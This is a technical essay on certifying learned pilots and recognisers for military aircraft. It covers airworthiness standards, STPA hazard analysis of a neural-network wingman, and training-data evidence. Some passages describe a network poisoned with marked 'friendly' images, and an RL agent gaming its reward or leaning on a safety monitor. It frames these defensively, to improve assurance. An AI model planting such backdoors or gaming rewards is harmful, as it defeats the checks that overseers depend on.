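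How strict a probability limit is depends on its unit. For airworthiness, the Air Force measures probability per flight hour or per sortie. If an aircraft flies 8,000 hours in its life, a limit of one in a million per flight hour allows roughly 8,000 times as much risk as one in a million per lifetime.

The standard treats software separately because of doubts that the probability of a software failure can be estimated from past data. It instead considers how much control the software has and how severe the result of a failure could be. Software that can cause a catastrophe on its own gets the most rigorous treatment, which includes analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. Analysing a neural network's code, however, reveals little about how the network will behave.

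Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and its 2023 edition says they must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must reduce the chance of attacks on unintended targets. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A jet whose pilot selects each target normally does not need these reviews because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous, but it must still be tested. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

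The Pentagon has also written test guidance for AI. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing, in which ordinary military users try to carry out realistic missions with the system. A guidebook on testing during development followed in February 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. This left fewer people to check whether programmes followed the guidance, which did not change.

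Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed the priority. Under it, the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Most of the documents described above are departmental policy, so in principle the board could waive many of their requirements. It cannot waive the law that requires major programmes to complete operational testing before full production, and the strategy did not repeal the airworthiness criteria or Directive 3000.09. An engineer in 2026 must therefore produce roughly the same evidence as before, but has less protection against a manager who wants to skip some of it.

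### Europe and the unfinished civil rules

European countries approve their own military aircraft with help from shared criteria. Edition 3.1 of the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follows edition C of the American handbook, which the United States replaced for new work in May 2026.

The European Defence Agency's white paper of May 2025, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, brings together ethical principles, existing standards, verification methods and human factors, and recommends a common European approach. It is not binding on manufacturers. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A European engineer can use the white paper as a checklist, but the obligations come from national authorities and contracts.

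All these authorities borrow from civil aviation. JSP 936 tells projects to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military ones for anything specific to defence. But the civil rules for learned components are incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025. They mainly cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and models that finish learning before use. The joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft at that time, and its first edition was also aimed at models that finish learning before use.

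Dogfighting agents fall largely outside this work, because engineers train them by reinforcement learning and want them to choose manoeuvres with little supervision. No civil standard for such agents exists yet, so a company cannot truthfully claim that its combat agent exceeds one. It can still compare the agent with the general civil rules on how often an aircraft may fail.

### How many losses each standard allows

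Here the military targets are clearly lower. The table compares civil and military limits, which cover failures of the aircraft itself and exclude enemy fire.

| Aircraft | Limit for each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | Limit for all such causes together, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large civil airliner | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million (assuming 100 conditions) |
| Smallest civil aeroplanes, with one piston engine | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 (assuming 10 conditions) |
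| British military aircraft, traditional design target | – | about 1 in a million |
| US Air Force aircraft, expected once the design is mature | – | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Fixed-wing military drones above 150 kg, NATO standard | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

The airliner's total comes from the Concorde-era calculation, which divided one loss in 10 million hours among a hundred failure conditions. The better-known figure of one in a billion is the limit for each condition, so comparing it with a military total would exaggerate the difference a hundredfold. When totals are compared, the British target still allows about ten times as many losses as the airliner's, and the American range allows ten to a hundred times as many. The gap disappears for the smallest civil aeroplanes, whose figures match NATO's for drones.

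An air force with 200 uncrewed jets that each fly 300 hours a year would fly 60,000 hours a year in all. At one loss per 100,000 hours, it would lose a jet to technical failure about every 20 months, compared with about once in 167 years at the airliner's rate.

The drone figure also covers only some drone losses. NATO defines a catastrophic failure mainly as an uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone. A drone that steers itself into an empty area and breaks up there falls into a lesser category with a looser limit. This is a sensible way to protect people on the ground.

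All these figures are design targets. The US Air Force warns that predicted loss rates cannot establish the actual rate, because accidents also have causes such as pilot error. Predictions are even less reliable for a learned agent, because nobody has decades of failure records for similar components.

### What the military standard adds and what it gives up

Military rules are stricter than civil ones about attacks by an enemy. Civil regulators consider hackers, but they do not expect an air force to study an airliner's camera software to defeat it. JSP 936 requires a security analysis of the AI that covers attempts to poison its training data and inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on moving civilian research into defence, argues that hostile conditions undermine assurance that relies on testing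 alone. The agent described earlier, which loses targets near the sun, is an example of this problem.

Military flying is also more demanding. Civil rules require an airliner's structure to withstand manoeuvres of at least 2.5 times the force of gravity, while fighters routinely reach nine. Approval for gentle turns doesn't show that a component will work in hard ones, where sensors may lose the target and small errors leave little time to recover. The British directive requires anyone who buys a civil autonomous system for defence to identify these differences and test the AI for any drop in performance. The US Department of the Air Force applies a similar rule to whole aircraft. When it contracts for flights by civil aircraft, its airworthiness official checks for gaps between what the FAA certified and how the Air Force intends to use them.

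A machine-learning system that controls weapons could mistake a bus for a missile launcher and destroy it, a kind of error with no equivalent in civil aviation. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence about this kind of error, and lawyers must check that any new weapon complies with the law of armed conflict.

The military standard is looser on independence because armed forces approve their own aircraft. Britain separates the roles more than the US Air Force does, since the Military Aviation Authority writes the rules and a duty holder accepts the risk. Def Stan 00-056 requires contractors to give an independent safety auditor reasonable access to safety information, but only if the Ministry of Defence appoints an auditor. Contractors face some outside pressure because they cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

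Exceptions are also easier to obtain in military aviation than in civil aviation. Under JSP 936, projects can tailor requirements that their AI cannot meet, and American officials can accept the risk of not meeting a criterion. Civil regulators grant exemptions too, but an airline cannot justify one by urgent military need.

Military standards are higher than civil ones only in some respects. A military system may have to withstand threats that no airliner faces, but its owner tolerates more crashes and approves the system in-house. A buyer told that a standard is "higher" should ask which rule is meant and compare it with the civil rule on the same subject.

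### The case for taking more risk in war

Military leaders give a serious reason for tolerating more risk. In the Ministry of Defence letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and senior officials warned that Britain would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries. Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, argued in the ministry's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* that the side that adopts technology faster will win. A UK Parliament committee has also urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk-taking.

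The argument is strongest when an uncrewed aircraft replaces a crewed one. Suppose enemy defences shoot down 10 crewed jets in every 1,000 sorties. An uncrewed jet faces the same defences, and faulty software destroys another 5 per 1,000, which is far too many by civil standards. Using the uncrewed jets would lose 15 aircraft per 1,000 sorties but no crews. Holding them back for another year of testing would lose 10 crewed jets, and perhaps the people in them, for every 1,000 sorties flown in that time. The decision should therefore weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using the system.

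But the calculation needs the figure of 5, which comes from the testing that a rushed programme would skip. Without that testing, the commander doesn't know whether the software will destroy 5 drones or 300, or whether it will hit a friendly aircraft. The 5 losses may also not be independent, and an average measured before the war gives no protection against drones being lost together. Every drone runs the same software, so an enemy who discovers a manoeuvre that makes the agent dive into the ground could destroy a whole formation in one afternoon.

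The trade-off also changes in peacetime, when most military flying is training, often over people who have accepted no risk and gain nothing from a hurried approval. Crewed aircraft face no enemy fire on these flights, so the software's 5 losses per 1,000 sorties would have almost no benefit to offset them. An approval given for a defended combat zone should not carry over to a training flight near a town.

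CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from an American think tank, says that recent reforms made British procurement faster but did not necessarily address what is distinctive about AI, including the specialist judgement needed to tell whether it works. As one remedy, the defence secretary's letter proposes exploring with the government's AI Security Institute ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Quick general tests would help buyers reject bad models, but they could not replace a safety case for a particular aircraft and its missions.

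The better British rules allow for urgency without hiding the risk it adds. JSP 936 requires those who own a risk to understand the uncertainty behind it and tell everyone involved in the operation. Def Stan 00-056 recognises that operational necessity may delay a safety improvement, and sets the aim of restoring safety as soon as possible. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US military, offers a practical way to do this. A system's developers would state each claim about it explicitly and attach the evidence as they gather it. A commander who cannot wait could then see that, for example, the agent has passed its collision tests but has never flown against jamming, and keep it away from jammers until it has been tested against them.

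## Finding the hazards of a neural-network pilot

Engineers can only grade a hazard in a risk matrix if somebody has listed it. They traditionally build the list by asking how parts break. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work out what happens if each part, such as a pump or a relay, fails. In a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event, such as loss of pitch control, and trace back the combinations of failures that could produce it. If they know how often each part fails, they can also calculate how often to expect the event.

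Neither method works well for a neural network. Suppose a wingman flown by a network steers into its leader because no leader ever braked sharply in training. The sensors, processor and control surfaces all worked, and the network computed what its weights specify. An analyst could add a box labelled "network gives wrong command" to the fault tree, but nobody knows how often that will happen, and the box doesn't show when the command will be wrong.

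Hand-written software can also destroy an aircraft when no part has failed. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, an error the company corrected with a software change. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring and had made only about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties. Neither account mentions a failed component or machine learning.

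### Asking when a command is unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a person or a program gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be wrong information, bad timing or a badly designed rule.

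McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, used the method on a remotely piloted model of an airliner. Their treatment of the flaps, which let an aircraft fly slowly without stalling, shows the steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning the outcomes nobody will accept. Theirs included injury, damage to the aircraft and loss of test data.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss, and turn each into a constraint. "Loss of controlled flight" becomes "the aircraft must remain in controlled flight".
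3. Draw who or what commands each part of the system, and what information comes back.
4. For each command, ask whether it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to hold it too long or too briefly. Raising the flaps at low speed can cause a stall.
5. Look for causes. The operator may think the aircraft is flying faster than it is, because the speed display is wrong or has no mark for the stall speed.
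6. Write requirements. The operator must know the stall speed, cross-check the airspeed and say each command aloud before giving it.

A search for broken parts would miss a display that lacks a stall mark, because the display has not failed. McCafferty and Bumgardner examined 33 commands and found 73 unsafe versions of them.

### Have Leash

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), led by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board.

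The team named five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. It then identified six hazards. The aircraft might:

- come too close to another aircraft or the ground;
- go out of control;
- leave its permitted airspace;
- manoeuvre hard enough to injure the pilot or overstress the airframe;
- lose its recorded data before anyone can analyse them;
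- fail to carry out the planned operations.

Hobbs and colleagues also wrote "soft" constraints, which the wingman may break briefly. For example, within 500 feet of the leader, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and stay below the leader, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. Crossing the leader's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it could cause a loss of control. The developers would penalise violations of the soft constraints in training, but in flight only the safety pilot would guard against them.

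In the control diagram, the network sends its pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to a run-time assurance system. This independent monitor changes any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its airspace, then sends the commands to a selector, which passes them to the airframe. A separate envelope monitor, part of the test aircraft's existing equipment, hands control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed and angle of attack, or if the pilot asks for control. While working through this diagram, the team found that it needed more signals, including a warning to the pilot when no command reaches the selector.

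The table gives some of the unsafe commands.

| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network steers the wingman too close to the leader | Training took no account of the safety constraints | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, run the monitor during training, or both |
| The monitor sends a speed that the selector misreads | One uses feet per second and the other knots | The monitor's output must match the units and format the selector expects |
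| The monitor's correction arrives too late | The calculation overran its time slot | The monitor must finish within part of the slot |
| The monitor sends no correction when the wingman is too close | The crew switched it off, then on again when the aircraft was already too close | The cockpit interface must check the separation and warn the crew first |
| The safety pilot takes over too early and spoils the test point | The pilot does not know the monitors' limits well | Brief the limits before every test |
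| The leader sends a wrong position | Sensor error or corrupted data | Check that the position is plausible; if the error is too large, follow a contingency plan |

The mismatched units show why the method includes checking connections between components. A selector expecting knots would read a command for 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) as 500 knots, even though both programs could pass all their own tests.

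The tables for the monitor's commands cover wrong, missing and late commands, but not ones that last too long. This may be because the monitor issues a new command every cycle and never holds one. But a whole intervention can still last too long. If the monitor kept the wingman turning away after the danger had passed, it could push the wingman out of its airspace.

Many of the requirements are still too vague to test. One requires the monitor to activate only when necessary, and several require a contingency plan that nobody has written yet. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress and leave the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions to the design stage. Testers cannot pass a monitor until the designers set those rates.

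### When the assumptions go

Have Leash would take place by day in clear weather. The leader would fly planned manoeuvres, within height limits that rule out hitting the ground. There would be no enemy and no other traffic nearby, except perhaps a camera aircraft at a safe distance. If any of these conditions changed, the people involved would notice and the pilots would end the test. These conditions are sensible for a first flight, but few of them will hold for a combat aircraft.

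Removing the safety pilot would change the design most. The selector hands control to the pilot whenever it has a fault or receives no command. Seven of the 16 requirements on the monitor's output involve warning the people on board or having them step in. The network and the collision monitor use the same position reports, so one wrong report could mislead both, but the pilot can also look out of the window. An uncrewed version would therefore need an automatic fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that breaks away to an agreed height. It would also need another way to locate the leader that does not share the faults of the position reports, such as a radar or camera.

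Night, cloud and low flying would bring back hazards that the test plan avoids, such as icing and high ground. An enemy could jam the satellite navigation or send false positions. If the aircraft carries weapons, the list of losses must also include an attack on the wrong target. With no one in the cockpit, some limits would loosen, such as how hard the aircraft may turn. Safeguards may also conflict. For example, a monitor that blocks a violent turn to prevent a collision with the leader may leave the wingman in the path of a missile.

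Larger formations add unsafe combinations of commands. For example, two wingmen might each make a turn that would be safe on its own to avoid the leader, but hit each other. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, extended STPA to search for such combinations. The extended method found causes in a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, used another extension, focused on coordination, to study an AI wingman in air combat. That analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causes, and 83 design recommendations. Pennington and Hobbs later co-wrote a journal article on the method, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025).

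*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied the coordination method to a Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three reconnaissance drones. Some operators could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion. Alerts sometimes overwhelmed them, and they were unsure whether a drone would continue with its task. These problems can all occur without a malfunction, and they could be worse in a fighter cockpit, where the person supervising the drones is also flying.

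### What the analysis can miss

Analysts can question only the commands that appear in their diagram. In McCafferty and Bumgardner's project, team members insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, although the documents indicated that it did. The engineer who had programmed the controller confirmed that the instruction was in the code but had been disabled, so a diagram drawn from the documents alone would have been wrong. To keep the work manageable, the team excluded unsafe commands that depended on several failures or on another unsafe command coming first, although real accidents often happen that way.

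A diagram of the aircraft in flight also leaves out training, where many of a learned component's faults begin. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. Have Leash deals with training mostly in the single row about penalties, but a network may learn to accept a penalty in return for a larger reward. If it loses 5 points for passing too close to the leader and gains 50 for reaching its position early, it may learn to cut across the leader's nose. Running the monitor during training may also teach the network to fly at the limit and rely on the monitor to correct it.

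Qi and colleagues propose adding the developers, the data and the training process to the diagram. Analysts can then examine the reward as they would a command, by asking when giving or withholding it would train the network to behave dangerously.

Even a complete diagram does not explain why a network chose a particular turn. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore look for causes by experiment. They split a mission into phases, disturb the conditions in each and record where the agent fails. In a simulation funded by the US Army, their drone got past a tree in every run in still air, but in only 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

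The 95% success rate did not show that, even in still air, the drone sometimes passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues still judged it safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with their own constraint. If 95% means 19 successful runs out of 20, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. They proposed retraining the agent with more wind and a penalty for passing too close, but did not report the results.

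STPA also gives no measure of likelihood. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that this is deliberate because invented probabilities look more accurate than they are. Without probabilities, the team could not dismiss an unsafe command by claiming that "the operator would never do that". But a programme with 290 scenarios has to decide which to address first, and American airworthiness officials need a probability to grade a risk. Experiments can help estimate that probability. If the wind reached 9 metres per second on 2% of flights and the simulator were accurate, wind of that strength would account for failures on about 0.9% of flights (45% of 2%).

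Failure analysis and fault trees remain the better tools for pumps, batteries and wiring. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it hard to identify particular hardware faults with STPA, and they could not use it to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries. STPA also took much longer than their usual hazard review. A team assessing a neural-network pilot needs both kinds of analysis, and its fault trees can include the hardware failures that STPA shows would give the network or its monitor false information.

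The evidence that STPA finds more hazards is encouraging but comes partly from its advocates. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored project, and Thomas also co-wrote the method's handbook. Specialists from aviation authorities and NASA used STPA on real systems and found flaws that separate teams using standard methods had overlooked. Most of the specialists also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably, though those problems were already well known by then.

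The specialists also pointed out that companies have little reason to show regulators the results of a more thorough analysis, since every new hazard raises questions and may delay approval. A short list of hazards may therefore mean only that the company didn't look hard. Reviewers can check by asking for the control diagram and working through a few commands of their own choosing.

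## Evidence from the data, the training and the model itself

Hazard analysis produces requirements, such as a limit on how close a wingman may come to its leader. On the ground, engineers can gather much of the evidence that a learned component meets its requirements. They can inspect its training data, the records of its training and the finished network.

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, lists this evidence in detail for civil aviation. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests, but EASA uses a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers prepare data, train the network and test it on a development computer. In the second, they convert it for the aircraft's computer and test it again. The draft industry standard has the same shape, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone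 Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

| Step | What the makers do | What a reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating domain | List the conditions that matter, with a range for each | A table of parameters, ranges and dependencies, with experts' reviews |
| Set data requirements | Fix the accuracy, origin, labelling rules and independence the data must have | A requirements document for the data |
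| Check the data | Look for gaps, wrong proportions and wrong labels | Counts for each part of the domain, statistical test results, a trail back to the source |
| Train | Record the design, settings, software and starting weights | Training curves, validation scores, evidence that a repeat gives a similar network |
| Verify the trained model | Run it on unseen data, with noise, bad weather and inputs from outside the domain | Error rates, and an analysis of which conditions the tests covered |
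| Verify it on the target computer | Convert it and repeat the tests | A comparison with the original model, and running times |

Every later step refers back to the operating domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also treats defining this domain as central. For a runway detector, the parameters would include distance and weather, along with factors pilots seldom consider, such as the camera's contrast and blur from vibration. The component's domain may be narrower than the aircraft's. If the aircraft is allowed to land in light fog but the detector's domain covers only clear air, something else has to guide the landing in fog.

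### How much data is enough

Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if conditions appear in the same proportions as in service. These aims can conflict. If one landing in a thousand takes place in snow, a representative set of 5,000 landings contains about five snowy ones, too few to learn from or test on. Durand and colleagues therefore recommend adding rare cases to the test set and weighting them by how often they will occur.

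EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each make a million combinations. Durand and colleagues had about 36,000 runway images, so at least 96% of those combinations would be empty. For the performance tests, EASA expects a check that covers only every pair of parameters, which here means 1,500 combinations. A data set could pass that check with plenty of wet runways at dusk and plenty of steep approaches at dusk, but no steep approach to a wet runway at dusk.

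The makers must also put a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than it did in training. EASA gives one formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the limit does not hold, and d measures how many different patterns a model of that type could fit. If d is one million, keeping the gap below one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA concedes that for large networks such limits are often useless without an unreasonable amount of data.

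The alternative is a large test set that the developers never see. Durand and colleagues kept back 3,488 real images, but these came from only nine flights, and consecutive pictures of one landing look much alike. If the images were independent, a test with no mistakes would show with 95% confidence that the detector errs on fewer than one image in 1,160. If they are counted as nine approaches, the same result would show only that the detector fails on fewer than 28% of approaches, whereas the requirement was one failure in 10,000.

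Durand and colleagues used simulated landing approaches to close that gap. They deliberately stopped the calculation early, at an estimate of 58 failures in 10,000, to show what a maker can do after falling short. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better. This is a legitimate fix, provided the aircraft has other guidance until then.

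They also trained the detector on every runway at the 65 airports their cargo airline used, so that the training data would cover every runway in normal service. An air force can do this for its own bases, but not for an opponent's new aircraft, of which it may have only a few blurred photographs.

### Whether the training records matter

Durand and colleagues argue that approval needs only the finished network and the sealed test data. They compare this with hardware, which engineers can qualify by testing without knowing every step of its manufacture. They regard full training records as good practice but less critical. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) took the opposite view, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

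Durand and colleagues have a good case for a runway detector with an ample test set, because poor training should show up as poor results. Their case is much weaker when someone wants the system to fail. Suppose an enemy adds a few hundred images to the training data, each showing an aircraft with a small white mark on its tail and labelled "friendly". The network may learn to classify aircraft with the mark as friendly and still score perfectly on a test set in which no aircraft has the mark. A military reviewer should insist on records of where each image came from, because they give some chance of finding the tampering.

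Repeating the training also shows how much a network's performance depends on chance. EASA expects makers to study what happens when they change some of the data or the random starting weights. If five repeats produce four good networks and one that fails at night, the makers' chosen network was good partly by luck, and the next update may be worse.

The sealed test set also needs protection from the developers. Durand and colleagues assign all the images from a single landing to the same set and give the test set to a separate team. When the network fails, that team tells the developers what kind of failure it was but does not give them the images.

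Even a well-tested network can change when it is converted to run on the aircraft. Conversion often rounds the weights to save memory and time. The runway detector ignores any detection with a confidence below 0.7, so if rounding lowers a score from 0.701 to 0.699, it misses the runway. Durand and colleagues therefore calculate the final results on the converted network. EASA also requires makers to assess differences in the mathematical software and hardware. A correct turn command may be useless if it arrives half a second late, and EASA warns that existing guidance does not account for the complicated timing of graphics processors, on which many networks run.

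### How far the existing standards stretch

Existing standards may be enough for a machine-learning component whose failure would have only minor effects. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through these standards objective by objective and concluded that a learned component can meet all the objectives for level D, the level for minor failures.

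The argument depends on treating the trained network as what DO-178C calls low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. Engineers write ordinary requirements for the function, such as a minimum detection rate, and train the network before software development begins. Programmers then receive the trained network as a finished design and turn its additions and multiplications into code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace each weight to a purpose. The developers must still test the finished program against the ordinary requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

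Dmitriev and colleagues assume that the network learns from labelled examples and stops learning before flight, and that conventional methods cover all the software around it. Even under these assumptions, the argument fails at level C. Developers would have to check the low-level requirements and show that tests cover them, which nobody can do when those requirements are a table of weights. Measuring code coverage would not help, because in one experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues cite, a single random input exercised all of a network's code.

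So the argument succeeds because level D requires less, and it tells us nothing new about the network. That is reasonable for a function whose failure is a nuisance. The draft industry standard for learned components would reach one level higher. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, limits the standard's first edition to level C and to networks trained on labelled examples. Unless an independent safeguard contains its errors, a network that could fly an aircraft into its leader would normally fall under level A or B, which neither route covers.

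### A score for assurance

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) built on this work by automating some of the checking. Software looks for wrong labels, unbalanced data and changes in the data over time, while people review documents and watch operators use the system. The results go into an "assurance profile", which the researchers compare to a nutrition label. They tried the method on Air Sight, an experimental system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft.

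| Process | Score out of 100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management (control of versions and changes) | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance", and Sridhar and colleagues judged Air Sight to have met the criteria for level D. But their scale rates anything below 60 as "insufficient", and quality assurance scored 52.5. Operators had trouble interpreting the system in fast-changing scenes, and monitoring showed that it was encountering vehicles not included in its training. Averaging hides this weakness, since even a score of zero for quality assurance would leave the total at 64.2, still a grade above insufficient. A profile is more useful if it sets a minimum for each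 line and does not combine the lines into a total.

The high scores also need scrutiny. Robustness testing scored 92, but when the team added random noise to the images, Air Sight found 75% of the vehicles, and 79% of its detections were correct. Sridhar and colleagues called the loss of performance minimal but did not give the figures for clean images. Whether it is acceptable to miss one vehicle in four depends on how the crew uses the system's output.

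A larger problem with calling Air Sight low-criticality is that its output may influence tactical decisions, as Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge. Labelling a bus as a troop carrier would not harm the aircraft, but it could lead to a bad tactical decision. A military project should therefore grade a recogniser by the worst decision that could follow from its label, as well as by its effect on the flight.

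### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification checks a network over a whole region of inputs at once, whereas tests check it only at chosen inputs. An engineer specifies the region and a property that the output must have for every input in it. A program then tries to prove that the property holds. If it fails, it may find an input that breaks the property, called a counterexample, or run out of time.

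A made-up network with two neurons shows how this works. It controls a wingman's speed, using the gap to the leader (g, in hundreds of feet) and the closing speed (c, in tens of knots):

h₁ = max(0, g − c)

h₂ = max(0, g + c − 4)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 2.5

A positive y is a command for the wingman to speed up. The property requires y to stay negative whenever the gap is 200 to 400 feet and the wingman is closing at 10 to 30 knots, which means g is between 2 and 4 and c is between 1 and 3.

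A verifier might begin with rough limits. Over this region each neuron's value lies between 0 and 3, so y can be no higher than 3 − 0 − 2.5 = 0.5. That doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because h₁ may never be 3 while h₂ is 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is off (zero) or on:

- If it is off, g + c is at most 4. Since c is at least 1, g − c is then at most 2, and y is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.
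- If both neurons are on, y = (g − c) − (g + c − 4) − 2.5 = 1.5 − 2c, which is also at most −0.5.
- If only the second is on, y is at most −2.5.

These cases cover the whole region, so the wingman never speeds up there. Now suppose retraining changes the last number from 2.5 to 1.9. At a gap of 400 feet and a closing speed of 10 knots, y becomes 3 − 1 − 1.9 = 0.1, and the verifier reports that point as a counterexample. The property fails in about 1.3% of the region, so 50 random tests would miss the fault about half the time.

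The best-known aviation case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had stored the best advice for many possible encounters in tables of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables using far less memory. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, took five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scored five possible instructions.

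In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check these networks. One property covered encounters with another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks they checked for this property would output "clear of conflict" anywhere in that region. For a different property, it found an encounter in which a network gave advice it should not have given. This counterexample showed the designers exactly which case to examine.

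### What the tools can prove now

A network with 300 neurons that can each be on or off has, in principle, 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of them because rough limits often show that a neuron stays either on or off throughout the region. In 2023, Durand and colleagues still considered formal verifiers too slow for real aerospace models and limited to small networks of a simple type.

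The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can nevertheless prove properties of some image networks with millions of weights. The difficulty of a proof depends as much on the range of inputs it covers as on the size of the network. These proofs typically take one image and allow each pixel to change very slightly. Few neurons switch on or off within such a small range, so the verifier has few cases to check. Proving something about every picture of a runway in rain is a far larger task, even for the same network.

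AI systems can now also write long mathematical proofs that a small, separate program checks line by line. The reviewer has to trust only the checker and the statement it checked, not the AI. This could help most where a proof needs ingenuity, for example to combine a property of the network with the equations of the aircraft's motion. It is less clear how much it helps when the obstacle is the number of cases. Engineers should not call a proof infeasible just because tools could not manage it a few years ago.

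Even with a stronger prover, engineers must supply a mathematical statement to prove. "The network recognises a hostile aircraft" is not such a statement, because nobody can specify exactly which arrays of pixels show a hostile aircraft. If someone could, that definition could replace the network. Engineers can state that the label on a particular image must not change if the pixels change slightly. Proving this does not show that the label is correct, since a wrong label would also stay the same. In 2024, EASA described formal methods as limited to local evaluations, though it saw uses for them in finding difficult test cases and in checking that conversion has not altered a network.

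A manoeuvring agent can be a better candidate for proof than an image recogniser, because it may take in only a few dozen numbers, such as positions and speeds, and some of its safety requirements concern exactly those numbers. For example, an engineer can state that the agent must never turn towards the lead aircraft when within 500 feet of it. But a proof about single commands doesn't show that a sequence of commands keeps the aircraft apart, because that also depends on how quickly the agent's aircraft responds. The proof also assumes that the reported positions are correct. It may assume exact arithmetic too, but the aircraft's computer rounds every result, and researchers have constructed inputs for which rounding alone violates a "proved" property.

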